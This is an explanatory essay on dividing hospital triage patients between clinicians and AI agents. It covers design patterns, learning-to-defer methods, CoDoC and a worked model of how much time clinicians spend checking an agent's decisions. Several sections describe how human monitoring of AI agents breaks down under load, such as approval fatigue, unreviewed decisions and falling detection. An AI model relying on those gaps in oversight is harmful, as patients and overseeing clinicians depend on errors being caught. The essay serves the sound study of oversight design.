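# Dividing patients between clinicians and AI: speed, trust and the work of oversight

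## What it means to divide patients between a clinician and an AI agent

Dynamic task allocation means dividing cases between a person and an AI agent during the work, and the division can change from case to case. In medicine, the cases are patients, and an agent is an AI system that can make decisions about them itself instead of only advising.

Suppose one doctor is on duty in an emergency department during a pandemic, and a new patient arrives every minute. The doctor needs about two minutes to read a file and choose between intensive care, an ordinary ward and treatment at home, so the queue grows by one patient every two minutes, and people get sicker while they wait. An agent that took every second arrival would stop the queue from growing. But its patients would use the same beds as the doctor's, and she would still be responsible for the ward. To catch the agent's mistakes, she would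 have to check its work, and each minute she spent checking would reduce the time the agent saved her.

### Three designs

In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) described three ways to arrange this work, which they call team design patterns (TDPs). They tried them out in a simulation of pandemic triage, the sorting of patients by the care they will get.

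In the advice design (TDP-1), every patient goes to the clinician, so there is no allocation step. The agent recommends a level of care, gives figures such as the patient's chance of survival under each option, and states how confident it is. The clinician makes the decision and can overrule the advice until she commits to a choice. The drawback is that she still has to make every decision, and reading the advice adds to her work.

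In the divided design (TDP-2), the agent sorts the patients first. It sends some to the clinician, keeps the others, and explains the sorting and what it intends to decide for its own patients. The clinician and the agent then each decide for their own patients, though the clinician can change the allocation at any time, including by taking a patient back. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) later reversed the allocation step, so that the human hands patients to the agent. A clinician who reviews the agent's sorting may be tempted to leave it alone. Sorting the patients herself takes time up front, but she has presumably at least glanced at each patient she gives away.

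In the autonomous design (TDP-3, "supervised autonomy") the agent decides for all patients. Beforehand, the clinician goes through value elicitation, in which she answers questions about which considerations should count, such as age or profession, and developers build her answers into the agent's rule. During the work she watches and can ask for explanations, but she cannot stop or reverse an individual decision. The word "supervised" can mislead, because what she learns goes into the next round of elicitation and does not help the patients of the current shift. Van der Waa and colleagues had in mind tasks where people are too slow or communication is too unreliable for any other design, such as missile defence or underground search and rescue.

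### Which patients go to the agent

The divided design needs some principle for the sorting, and there are at least three candidates.

Sorting patients by difficulty gives the agent the straightforward cases and the clinician the hard ones. Van den Bosch and colleagues think this might combine the strengths of both, but warn that telling easy from difficult in advance "may be more difficult than it seems". A case often turns out to be hard only after somebody has started working on it.

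Sorting by confidence relies on the agent's estimate of how likely it is to be right, instead of a judgement about the patient. The agent decides the cases where this estimate is above a threshold and passes the rest to a clinician. This is known as deferral, and computer scientists have built formal algorithms for it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) mentions such uncertainty thresholds among the hand-over conditions that a person can set before an agent starts work. A simple confidence figure could be the share of similar past cases that the agent got right, but the less those cases resemble the current one, the less reliable the figure is. If the agent is wrong but its confidence is above the threshold, it will not pass the patient to a clinician.

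Van der Waa and colleagues propose sorting cases by moral weight. In their example, two patients need intensive care and only one bed is free. The agent recognises a dilemma, assigns both patients to the doctor and carries on with everyone else. This requires only enough of a model of human values to detect that a value is at stake, which is much less demanding than resolving the dilemma. The weakness is that the agent may fail to detect a dilemma. It would then make the kind of decision its designers did not equip it to make, and if its explanations were also inaccurate, the doctor would have little chance of finding out.

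The same patient may go to the clinician under one of these principles and to the agent under another. Two patients competing for the last intensive care bed may each be easy to assess, and the agent may be nearly certain that both need intensive care, yet choosing between them is a grave moral decision. A patient with baffling symptoms is hard to assess, but the decision carries less moral weight if the ward is empty. Van den Bosch and colleagues blur this distinction a little when they describe the clinician's share as the difficult, "potentially morally sensitive" tasks. Moral weight also depends as much on the number of free beds as on the patient. Someone who is a routine case at nine o'clock, with three beds free, may be competing with another patient for the last bed at noon. The agent's routine decisions use up beds, so they help determine when the clinician faces such dilemmas, even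 though the two caseloads are separate on the screen.

### What "overrule" can mean

The statement that a human can overrule the agent covers several different powers, and they protect different patients.

The clinician may be able to take back a patient assigned to the agent before it has decided, as in the divided design by van der Waa and colleagues. To do this, she has to notice the right patient in time and then do the assessment herself. If the agent decides within a second of the patient's arrival, she can't do this in practice.

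The doctor may instead be able to reverse a decision that the agent has already made. How much this helps depends on what has happened since. A ward assignment on a screen takes one click to change, but a patient whom the agent sent home has to come back, and freeing an intensive care bed means moving somebody out of it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies oversight by whether a person can step in before the output takes effect, however many minutes that takes, and I think this is the right distinction. A hospital that held the agent's decisions for ten minutes before acting on them would give the doctor a real veto, whereas a nightly review would correct the next day's decisions.

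Or she may be able to change the rule for next time, by revising the agent's instructions or asking its developers to retrain it. This is the only power she has in the autonomous design. It could prevent more harm in the long run than reversing any single decision, but it comes too late for the patient who prompted it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the same two jobs in radiology. A radiologist corrects an AI-written report for one patient, while a system designer watches performance over many cases and eventually retrains the system.

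Baum and Laux also distinguish between a gate, where nothing happens until the human contributes, and a switch, where the process runs by default and the human can redirect it. The advice design is a gate. The divided design is a switch for the agent's patients, so the agent's decision stands if the doctor does nothing. If a hospital required the doctor to sign each of those decisions, it would turn the switch into a gate and in effect return to the advice design.

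With a switch, a doctor who checks a decision and rightly leaves it alone does not change that patient's care. Baum and Laux insist that her checking still serves a purpose, because she would have stopped a bad decision. That is true, but it still takes her time, and if the agent is usually right, most of her checks will change nothing.

### Speed, workload, trust and reliance

"Faster" has three meanings that diverge once two parties share a queue. Speed per decision is the time from opening a file to committing to a choice. Speed per patient is the time from arrival to decision, including waiting. Speed for the whole queue is the time until everyone has a decision, or equivalently the number of patients per hour.

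Suppose twelve patients are waiting and the doctor needs two minutes for each. Alone, she finishes after 24 minutes, and the average patient gets a decision after 13. If an agent takes six of them and decides at once, she finishes after 12 minutes and the average falls to 3.5, but she needs the same two minutes per decision. A study that measured only her time per decision would find no gain. It would also miss any time she spent looking at the agent's six cases.

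Workload is the demand a task places on the person doing it. The standard questionnaire for measuring it is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After the task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort, their frustration, and how well they think they performed. Each scale runs from 0 to 100, and the performance scale runs from good to poor so that a higher number always means a heavier load. Researchers report either the plain average of the six ratings or a weighted one. To set the weights, each person chooses which scale mattered more in each of the fifteen possible pairs.

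The score covers the whole task, so it does not separate the work of treating one's own patients from oversight workload, which is the time and attention a clinician spends checking allocations, monitoring the agent's decisions and correcting them. A low score could also mean either that the agent reduced the clinician's work or that the clinician stopped monitoring it.

Trust is, roughly, the belief that the agent will do its part well. Van den Bosch and colleagues also cite a stricter definition: a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. A questionnaire may measure either, depending on its wording. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do. It is separate from control, since a doctor can trust an agent she cannot stop.

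Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the agent's output, whether or not one has checked it. In the advice design, that means following a recommendation. In the divided design, it mostly means leaving a patient where the agent put them, which a clinician can do without trusting the agent. A doctor with nine people waiting may believe the agent makes many mistakes but still leave its patients alone because she has no time to look. Gaube and colleagues call reliance appropriate when people intervene on wrong outputs and leave sound ones alone.

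Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking it or using one's own judgement, even when other information contradicts it. Agreeing with an agent is not evidence of this bias, because the agent may be right. To detect the bias, researchers need cases where the output is wrong and the clinician could have known. Dividing patients between clinicians and an agent makes detection harder, because the bias would show up as something the doctor did not do.

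### Meaningful human control

A doctor can trust and rely on an agent even if nobody controls what it does. The idea of meaningful human control came out of the debate on autonomous weapons, where states and campaigners agreed that people must keep such control over lethal force but had no theory of what it was. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) supplied one by adapting a philosophical account of when people are responsible for their own actions. The theory sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

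The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons and the facts that are relevant in the circumstances, so that it would have acted differently if they had been different. A system can get good results and still fail this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that correctly told wolves from huskies, but did so by the snow in the background. A triage agent could fail in the same way if it learned to give beds to people who came by ambulance, because those were the sickest patients in its training data, and so overlooked a very sick patient who walked in.

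An agent can also track one kind of reason and miss another. Baum and colleagues use a distinction between proximal reasons, which bear on the action at hand, and distal reasons, such as plans and values. An agent might respond correctly to each patient's symptoms and still disrupt the doctor's plan to keep one bed free for the evening.

The condition does not specify whose reasons count. They may be the operator's, the designers' or the legislators'. This is a difficulty in triage, because a doctor's own values and the official guideline can favour different patients. Control also does not guarantee good conduct, because a system can reliably track bad reasons.

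The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. It is not met if these two kinds of understanding are split between people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same gap would exist in a hospital if a software company knew its AI agent's limits but thought the ward doctor was responsible, and the doctor accepted responsibility but overestimated the agent.

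On this account, a doctor who approves every recommendation by reflex is not in control, even though she is present for each decision, so the advice design can fail the conditions. The autonomous design could in principle meet them, because an agent that works with nobody intervening might still be under control if people gave it the right reasons beforehand and someone can answer for the result.

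A more practical requirement for a clinician on shift is that she can make informed choices in time to influence the system, an idea Van der Waa and colleagues take from a NATO research group. She must be able to tell what the agent is about to do, and whether it is wrong, while she can still prevent it. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) turn this into a rule that nobody should have more authority than they are able to use, or more responsibility than authority, where ability includes having the time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) adds that the overseer needs self-control and a willingness to make the effort. An exhausted doctor at the end of a night shift might therefore be unable to oversee the agent effectively, even with all the controls she needs.

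Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that in their divided design, the clinician may feel in control because she can change the allocation, yet lack the time to do so accurately. Baum and colleagues think the problem is inherent in overseeing AI agents in general, because reviewing each action defeats the purpose of delegating, while reviewing overall patterns is too coarse. They propose that people do much of their work before and after the agent acts, by writing down its rules, values and hand-over conditions and then revising them in light of what happened. That would help, but Van den Bosch and colleagues point out that instructions will not cover every situation, and the agent has to improvise when they give no clear answer.

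An AI agent saves a clinician time only on patients the clinician does not also assess. The clinician's power to overrule the agent's decisions protects those patients only if the clinician has time to review their cases and can learn enough from them to judge those decisions. Checking therefore gives the clinician some control but uses up some of the time saved, and beyond a certain point the clinician would have been quicker working alone.

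## What theory predicts about time saved and time spent on monitoring

How much time an agent saves a doctor depends partly on which patients it gets. She has little to correct if it takes only patients it handles well, but even an agent that is accurate on average makes work for her if it takes patients it handles badly.

### Who should get which patient

Sorting by a confidence threshold comes from an older family of methods, called rejection learning, in which the algorithm incurs a fixed penalty for each case it passes on, regardless of who receives it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argued that it matters who receives the case, and called their alternative learning to defer. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the unpigmented kind. Rejection learning would send those patients to the doctor, but they are better off with the uncertain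 model if the doctor is even worse at spotting this kind. Similarly, if a doctor's decisions disadvantage some group, a less biased model should defer less often on patients from that group.

Each patient goes to the agent or the clinician, whichever has the lower score. The agent's score is its estimated probability of being wrong, and the clinician's is her estimated probability of being wrong plus a penalty for her time. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that if there is no penalty for her time and all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to defer to the clinician whenever she is at least as likely as the agent to be right. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) includes the time penalty as a fixed amount added to the expert's weighted error.

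Suppose the agent has an 8% chance of being wrong about a patient, and the doctor has a 5% chance but needs four minutes. If the hospital treats those four minutes as equivalent to one percentage point of error, deferring to the doctor totals 6 points against the agent's 8, so the doctor gets the patient. If it treats them as equivalent to four points, deferring totals 9 and the agent keeps the patient, although neither error rate has changed. The decision therefore depends on how much error is treated as equivalent to a minute of the doctor's time. Somebody has to choose that rate, and a sensible one would rise as the waiting room fills.

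The error estimates come from records of past decisions where the right answer is known. They are hard to make because the clinician may know things the agent does not, such as how the patient looked on arrival, and the agent has to predict when that knowledge will help without having it. Mozannar and Sontag also give a reason to train the agent and the deferral rule together. In their example, the expert is already excellent on the larger of two groups of cases. A simple model trained alone tends to fit both groups and does badly on both. Training it jointly with the deferral rule lets it leave the larger group to the expert and become good at the smaller one, so the best agent for a team may be mediocre by itself.

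A ward usually can't buy extra minutes of a doctor's time at a fixed price, though, because it has one doctor until the end of the shift. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, assume a fixed budget of human effort. For each case they estimate how much lower the expected error would be if a human took it instead of the algorithm, then rank the cases by that difference. Humans take the cases at the top of the list until the budget runs out, and the algorithm takes the rest.

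The ranking is by benefit, which is not the same as difficulty. Say the agent has a 20% chance of error on one patient and the doctor 18%, while on another patient the figures are 8% and 1%. If the doctor has time for only one of them, she should take the second. The first is much harder, but her attention would gain only two percentage points there, against seven. (If the two took very different amounts of time, the benefit per minute would be the better guide.)

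Raghu and colleagues tested this on photographs of the retina, which doctors grade for damage caused by diabetes. Doctors made errors on roughly 5.5% of the images and the algorithm on 4%. The best split between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, which beat automating everything even though the algorithm was more accurate than the doctors overall. Part of the gain was possible because the algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the images and many on a small set that humans could take over. The rest came from using the effort saved by automation to have more doctors look at each of the remaining images.

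That second gain depends on the effort actually being freed. In this framework, the images that go to the algorithm receive no human effort. Mozannar and Sontag likewise apply a penalty for using the expert only when the algorithm defers. But a doctor who has to monitor the agent's patients spends effort on them too.

### CoDoC

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is probably the medical system that took these ideas furthest towards practice. Researchers at Google and DeepMind built it for medical images. Hospitals often cannot retrain the diagnostic software they buy, so they cannot use joint training. CoDoC is instead added to an existing diagnostic AI system and uses only that system's confidence score, a number from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease).

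Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, describe how a deferral system learns when to send a patient to a clinician. It uses past cases that include the AI system's score, the clinician's opinion and the true answer, for instance from a biopsy. For each level of the score, it estimates how likely the AI system and the clinician each are to be right. They call the difference the advantage function. Because a data set may include very few cancers, they smooth the estimates so that a handful of cases does not determine the rule. Typically, patients with scores in the middle of the scale go to a clinician, and the AI system's answer is used for scores near 0 and 1. Another setting determines how much weight a missed cancer gets relative to a false alarm.

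Researchers tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed by biopsy within 39 months. In the UK, two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC sent only the uncertain cases through that process, false positives fell by 25% with no loss of detected cancers, and the number of human reads per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

The tuberculosis results are weaker but, I think, more informative. Dvijotham and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays from Dhaka with five commercial AI systems, and it improved on three of them. The other two were much better than the radiologists. For those two, the researchers calculated the best result that any rule based on confidence scores could have achieved, even if it was trained on the test cases, and found almost no room for improvement. So deferral may have no benefit for a hospital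 with a good enough AI system, at least if the decision to defer is based only on the confidence score.

All of these are simulations on old records. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) call the research "purely theoretical" and note that none of it took place in a real clinic. The fall in workload also assumes that nobody looks at the cases the AI system keeps. If one radiologist read each of those too, the total would be about 1.4 reads per case by rough arithmetic, and the saving would fall from two thirds to one third.

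Training a deferral rule for triage poses an additional problem, because developers have no record of right answers to moral dilemmas. They could train the rule on how sick patients turned out to be, but no test can settle which of two patients should have had the last intensive care bed in the way a biopsy can settle whether a woman had cancer.

Researchers have since dropped the assumption of a single expert whose abilities stay the same. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) deals with several experts, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who vary while the system is in use. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (2025), which *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites, adds control over how the workload is distributed. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep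 learning model and radiologist* applies a similar division to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at early scarring, and dividing the scans reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%. That figure also leaves out any time spent checking the model's share.

### A model of the doctor's time

A small model shows what happens once checking takes time. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real hospital. The doctor's average time per arriving patient, including patients who go to the agent, is

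T = c + (1 − a)h + a·r(m + e·k)

where

- a is the share of patients that the agent decides
- h is the time the doctor needs to decide a case herself
- c is the time she needs to check where a patient has been allocated
- r is the fraction of the agent's cases that she reviews
- m is the time one review takes
- e is the fraction of reviews that lead her to overrule the agent's decision
- k is the time she needs to redo a case after overruling it.

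Working alone, she would need h minutes per patient. Dividing the patients saves her time only if the time she no longer spends deciding, a·h, is greater than the time she now spends checking, c + a·r(m + e·k).

Suppose a decision takes the doctor four minutes and the agent takes half the patients. The doctor spends a quarter of a minute checking each allocation and reviews all of the agent's decisions. She overrules one in ten, and redoing each of those cases takes the full four minutes. If a review takes one minute, her average time per patient, T, is 0.25 + 2 + 0.5 × 1.4, or 2.95 minutes, so she can handle about 20 patients an hour instead of 15. If a review takes three and a half minutes, T is 4.2 minutes, and she would be faster without the agent. She breaks even when a review takes 3.1 minutes.

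In the slow case, dividing the patients saves no time overall, however many the agent takes. Each reviewed patient takes the clinician 3.9 minutes on average, including the occasional redone case, compared with four minutes if she decides herself. That saves a tenth of a minute per patient, which is less than the quarter of a minute she spends checking each allocation. With one-minute reviews, the division saves time once the agent takes about a tenth of the patients.

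In practice, a doctor who can't keep up will probably review fewer cases rather than let the queue grow indefinitely. Suppose 18 patients arrive each hour, nine of them go to the agent, and a review takes three and a half minutes. Checking the 18 allocations and deciding her own nine cases takes 40.5 minutes, which leaves 19.5 minutes for reviews. Reviewing all nine of the agent's cases would take 35.1 minutes, so she can review about five of them, and the other four go unchecked.

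If the unreviewed cases are like the reviewed ones, she would have overruled a decision in one in ten of them, or 0.4 patients an hour. That is about three patients in an eight-hour shift. The table shows how this changes with the number of arrivals.

| Patients arriving per hour | Share of the agent's cases she can review | Agent's cases unreviewed per hour | Decisions she would have overruled but never saw, per eight-hour shift |
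|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 90% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 18 | 56% | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 21 | 31% | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| 24 | 13% | 10.5 | 8.4 |

When arrivals rise by a third, from 18 to 24 patients an hour, the number of unreviewed cases rises by more than one and a half times. The clinician reviews cases in the time left after seeing her own patients, so a busy hour reduces reviewing first, while her own cases might still look normal.

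The model makes some favourable assumptions. It uses averages, but patients arrive in bunches, so a doctor whose work exactly fills the hour will still have people waiting. It leaves out the time she needs to find her place again after switching between her own patients and the agent's. It also treats every review as equally good. If she gets tired and her reviews shrink from three and a half minutes to one, T improves by 1.25 minutes, and the formula doesn't distinguish a doctor who has become efficient from one who has stopped reading. The value of m therefore has to be measured by observation, as some studies of clinicians reviewing an AI system's consultations have done.

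### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers met a version of this problem when they wanted one operator to control several robots. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a way to calculate the limit in 2003. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it back on track. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, is

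fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

A robot that runs alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention takes up a tenth of its operator's time, so she could in theory run ten. Mary Cummings and colleagues later pointed out that the real number is lower, because robots also wait while the operator is busy elsewhere or has not yet noticed that they need her.

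With the same invented numbers for the ward, the agent makes a decision every 6.7 minutes, and each decision takes 3.9 minutes to review and correct. Fan-out is therefore 1.7, so a doctor who did nothing else could comfortably supervise one such agent but not two. But her own patients and the allocations take up 67.5% of her hour, and the agent takes up another 58.5%, for a total of 126%.

Fan-out also assumes that neglect has visible effects, as when a robot gets stuck and stops moving. But an agent that wrongly sends a patient home carries on with the next one, and its screen looks the same as before. Its neglect time is effectively short, because the first bad decision can harm a patient, but the doctor gets no signal when that time has run out.

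### Why monitoring gets worse when the agent is good

The time model treats r as the doctor's choice, but people don't monitor at a constant level just because they intend to. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh showed this in a flight simulation in 1993. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault. They were much worse at catching those misses when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. This problem did not occur when watching the gauges was their only task. A doctor with her own caseload is in the same position as the participants who had other tasks.

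As an agent improves, the person watching it may become less able to catch its mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more the automation does, the less practice operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare occasion when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to current AI agents. They describe "approval fatigue", where users who must approve one step after another stop checking closely, and software developers who become too distant from an agent's code to find simple mistakes in it. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and on self-reports, and much of this evidence is about programming. It gives reasons to expect the same problems in hospitals but includes no measurements from them.

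Changing the division of patients during the shift might improve monitoring. In 1996 Parasuraman, Molloy and Mustapha Mouloua found that handing an automated task back to people for about ten minutes made them better at monitoring it afterwards. In a 2026 report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues similarly recommend keeping some decisions for humans so that they stay engaged and retain their skills. On a ward, this would mean giving the doctor some routine patients she does not strictly need to see, which would take time now but improve her monitoring later.

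Other forms of adaptive allocation respond to the operator's workload. Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell (2007) used signals such as brain activity to estimate the workload of people controlling simulated uncrewed aircraft, and the participants performed better when help arrived at moments of high load. For medicine, *Human-Clinical AI Agent Collaboration* (Kadem and Al-Khazraji, 2025) proposes, without an experiment, agents that adapt to physiological signs of cognitive load and disengage when the clinician is not paying enough attention.

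The two parts of that proposal can conflict. An overloaded doctor needs the agent to take more patients, but she is also the most likely to have stopped monitoring it, and if the agent then disengages, she gets its patients back when she is already overloaded. Shifting more patients to the agent may not improve oversight much, either. In the example with 18 arrivals and slow reviews, raising the agent's share from 50% to 70% gives the doctor 3.6 fewer cases to decide each hour. But even if she spends all of that time on reviews, about four of the agent's cases still go unchecked, because a review takes almost as long as a decision.

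### When output grows faster than review

The time model covers a single work shift, but several authors argued in 2026 that the same shortage can become permanent for whole institutions. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the condition for avoiding a shortage as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, the ratio C/(V × L) gives the share of outputs that reviewers can cover at full depth. For the doctor with 18 patients an hour, that is 19.5 minutes divided by 35.1, the same 56% as before.

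Naito also points out that if a proportion p of V outputs contain errors and reviewers detect a proportion d of those, the institution learns of only V·p·d errors, while V·p·(1 − d) pass through. As reviewers become overloaded, d falls, so a hospital that judged its agent by how many of its decisions doctors overruled might see that number drop and conclude that the agent had improved.

Naito is mainly concerned with places, such as patent offices, where anyone can submit material and AI makes it easy to produce. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the number in the previous month. If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, and hiring only delays this. With load growing at 30% a year and no further growth in capacity, doubling the number of reviewers delays that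 point by 2.6 years. The argument is theoretical, and Naito has not calibrated the constraint on real institutions.

Naito also says that AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff falls outside the argument, because the institution controls its caseload and extra supervision may keep pace. This seems right for a screening programme, which decides how many women to invite. It is less convincing for an emergency department in a pandemic, where the hospital does not control arrivals and can't train new doctors in a week. But patient numbers do not grow at a compound rate for years, so the hospital faces a surge rather than the permanent overload Naito describes.

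Reid and colleagues call the problem "oversight saturation" and treat it as measurable. They recommend setting a maximum review load per person and tracking how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on each and how often they overrule the agents. They would also insert known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Slowing or pausing agents is easier in an office than on a ward. If the hospital pauses the triage agent, its nine patients an hour go back to a doctor who can handle only 15 of the 18 arriving each hour. Adding a reviewer helps, but the hospital should then compare that with adding a second doctor to see patients.

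### Does every decision need watching?

This assumes that the doctor should review the agent's cases, but there is a good argument for reviewing only some of them. Reid and colleagues themselves suggest that automated policies can handle low-risk, reversible actions, leaving reviewers the irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact ones. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, sort tasks by risk and complexity and similarly conclude that AI can act alone on simple, low-stakes tasks and that human oversight should increase with risk.

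Review can also make decisions worse. Afroogh and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The loss was largest where the AI was better than the humans. A doctor reviewing a very accurate agent may therefore spend time replacing good decisions with bad ones, and the time model would count those mistakes towards e as if they were corrections.

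Selective review also saves time. If the doctor reviews one in five of the agent's cases at three and a half minutes each, T falls to 2.64 minutes and she can handle more than 22 patients an hour. How much protection this gives depends on how she picks the cases. A random fifth would contain about a fifth of the bad decisions. If she ranks the agent's cases by the expected benefit of her attention, as Raghu and colleagues do when first dividing cases, the top fifth could contain most of them. But the ranking relies on estimates of the agent's errors, and if it uses the agent's own confidence, the confident mistakes end up at the bottom of the list. She would probably want to review mostly cases that look risky, plus a few at random to find out what the ranking misses.

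So the objection holds where somebody can tell in advance which decisions carry little risk. That is a reasonable assumption for mammograms, since the reading of one woman's image does not affect the next woman's. It is much harder to tell when patients need the same hospital beds, because a decision about one patient can affect the others.

### Why shared beds make review slower

Suppose the agent gives an intensive care bed to a man with pneumonia. If beds were unlimited, the doctor could read his file and decide whether he needs intensive care, which might take a minute. If only two beds are left, she also has to decide whether someone else needs the bed more, so she has to look at the other candidates, including her own patients and those the agent has already placed. If each comparison takes half a minute and there are five other candidates, the review takes three and a half minutes.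 In the example above, the longer review would turn a saving of over a minute per patient into a loss of time.

Other terms in the model also rise. When the doctor overrules a bed assignment, she has to find another place for the man and decide who gets the bed, so k covers two patients instead of one. Her own decisions take longer because the number of free beds may have changed since she last looked, which raises h. A review may also become outdated, since later arrivals can turn a routine bed assignment into a contested one. Nurses and doctors who tried dividing patients in simulated pandemic triage reported losing the overview of the ward, as one would expect if the agent keeps changing their options.

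A hospital could keep reviews short by giving the agent and the doctor separate beds, say four each. The doctor could then judge the agent's decisions without consulting her own list. But one may run out of beds while the other still has one empty. Alternatively, the agent could pass every patient who competes for a scarce bed to the doctor, as van der Waa and colleagues suggest for moral dilemmas. This works while beds are plentiful. As the ward fills, more patients compete for the same beds, so the agent handles a smaller share of patients just when the doctor has the least time to take more.

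## Interviews with health professionals after simulated pandemic triage

In November 2020, van der Waa and colleagues asked seven health professionals in the Netherlands to try all three designs. Each person spent about two hours with one experimenter, triaging fictitious patients on a computer and talking about the experience. Four had done triage as healthcare volunteers, for instance with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. In the introduction to their paper, the researchers call the participants ambulance nurses, which doesn't match this description. They wanted to learn how people experience each design before running a larger experiment, so most of the results are participants' comments.

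### The simulated ward

Each round had 16 patients, in an order the researchers had chosen because it was likely to produce dilemmas. The left side of the screen listed the patients waiting for a decision. The right side showed a plan of the hospital, and a bar along the top counted occupied beds, recoveries and deaths. Participants could see each patient's age, profession, marital status, general fitness and severity of symptoms. They sent each patient to intensive care, to the ward, or home without care.

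Beds were scarce, so participants eventually had to choose who got the last one. Patients got worse without treatment while they waited for a decision, so taking longer over one could harm the others. The program sped up the illness so that patients recovered or died within the session.

Participants worked from guidelines based on real Dutch ones, and followed their own values where the guidelines gave no answer or seemed wrong. Everyone did the rounds in the same order, first alone, then with advice, then with patients divided between them and the AI, and finally with an autonomous agent. They thought aloud during the rounds. After each one they filled in questionnaires, mainly to give the experimenter something to ask about. They rated both the triage task and its pressures at about 76 out of 100 for realism, though two thought the patients arrived too fast.

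### How the agents decided

All the agents were simple. To build the agent that gave advice, the researchers asked ten people without medical expertise to choose care for 16 patients, with no limit on beds. The agent recommended the most popular choice, or the next most popular if no bed was free.

The agents in the divided and autonomous designs gave each patient a score:

score = symptoms + age + profession + gender + family situation

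Severe symptoms count as 3, average symptoms as 2 and mild symptoms as 1. The other four terms come from a questionnaire that participants answered before the divided round. For each characteristic, they could give one group priority or say that the characteristic should not count. A patient in the favoured group gains 0.25, anyone else loses 0.25, and the term is zero if the participant stated no priority. Patients who score 2.5 or more go to intensive care, those who score from 1.5 up to 2.5 go to the ward, and the rest go home.

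For example, a participant might favour people under 60, medical staff and people with children, and have no preference about gender. A 52-year-old nurse with two children and average symptoms starts with a score of 2 and gains 0.25 three times, so the agent sends her to intensive care with a score of 2.75. A 71-year-old retired carpenter with no children and severe symptoms starts at 3 and loses 0.25 three times, so the agent assigns the carpenter to the ward with a score of 2.25. If the participant had stated no priorities, the carpenter would have gone to intensive care and the nurse to the ward.

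So the answers can do much more than break ties between equally sick people. Two matching priorities are enough to move a patient with average symptoms into intensive care, and someone filling in four short questions might not expect that. The score also ignores fitness, even though the simulation used fitness to work out whether patients got better or worse. (The researchers added it to the agent's rule for Van den Bosch and colleagues' follow-up.)

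When two patients had the same score and only one bed was available, the agent passed them to the participant in the divided design and gave the bed to whoever came first in the autonomous design. This is a narrow definition of a dilemma, because a difference of half a point prevents a tie, even if it comes only from the patients' ages.

The definition also makes the number of patients sent to a participant depend on how many priorities they state. If a participant states none, every patient with severe symptoms scores exactly 3, so any two of them who compete for the last intensive care bed go to the participant. If a participant states four, severely ill patients can have any of five scores between 2 and 4, so ties are rarer and the agent keeps more of the contested cases. Participants who thought that age or profession should not count may therefore have received more of the hard decisions,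 and a heavier workload, than those with firm preferences. Van der Waa and colleagues do not report how many patients each person received, so readers can't check whether this explains any of the differences between participants.

### What people said about dividing the patients

Participants said the division helped them focus on their own patients and that the work went faster than with advice. They liked this pace but found the pace of the other two designs unpleasant. One participant deliberately left patients with the agent so that those patients would receive care earlier.

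The health professionals all said they trusted the agent's decisions about its patients, mostly because they understood how it assigned cases and knew that it used their own answers. But few checked much. Two said reading the explanations took too long and would make them do the task worse, so they left patients with the agent without reading why it had kept them. Four said they made little use of the explanations, and participants suggested replacing the text with something visual.

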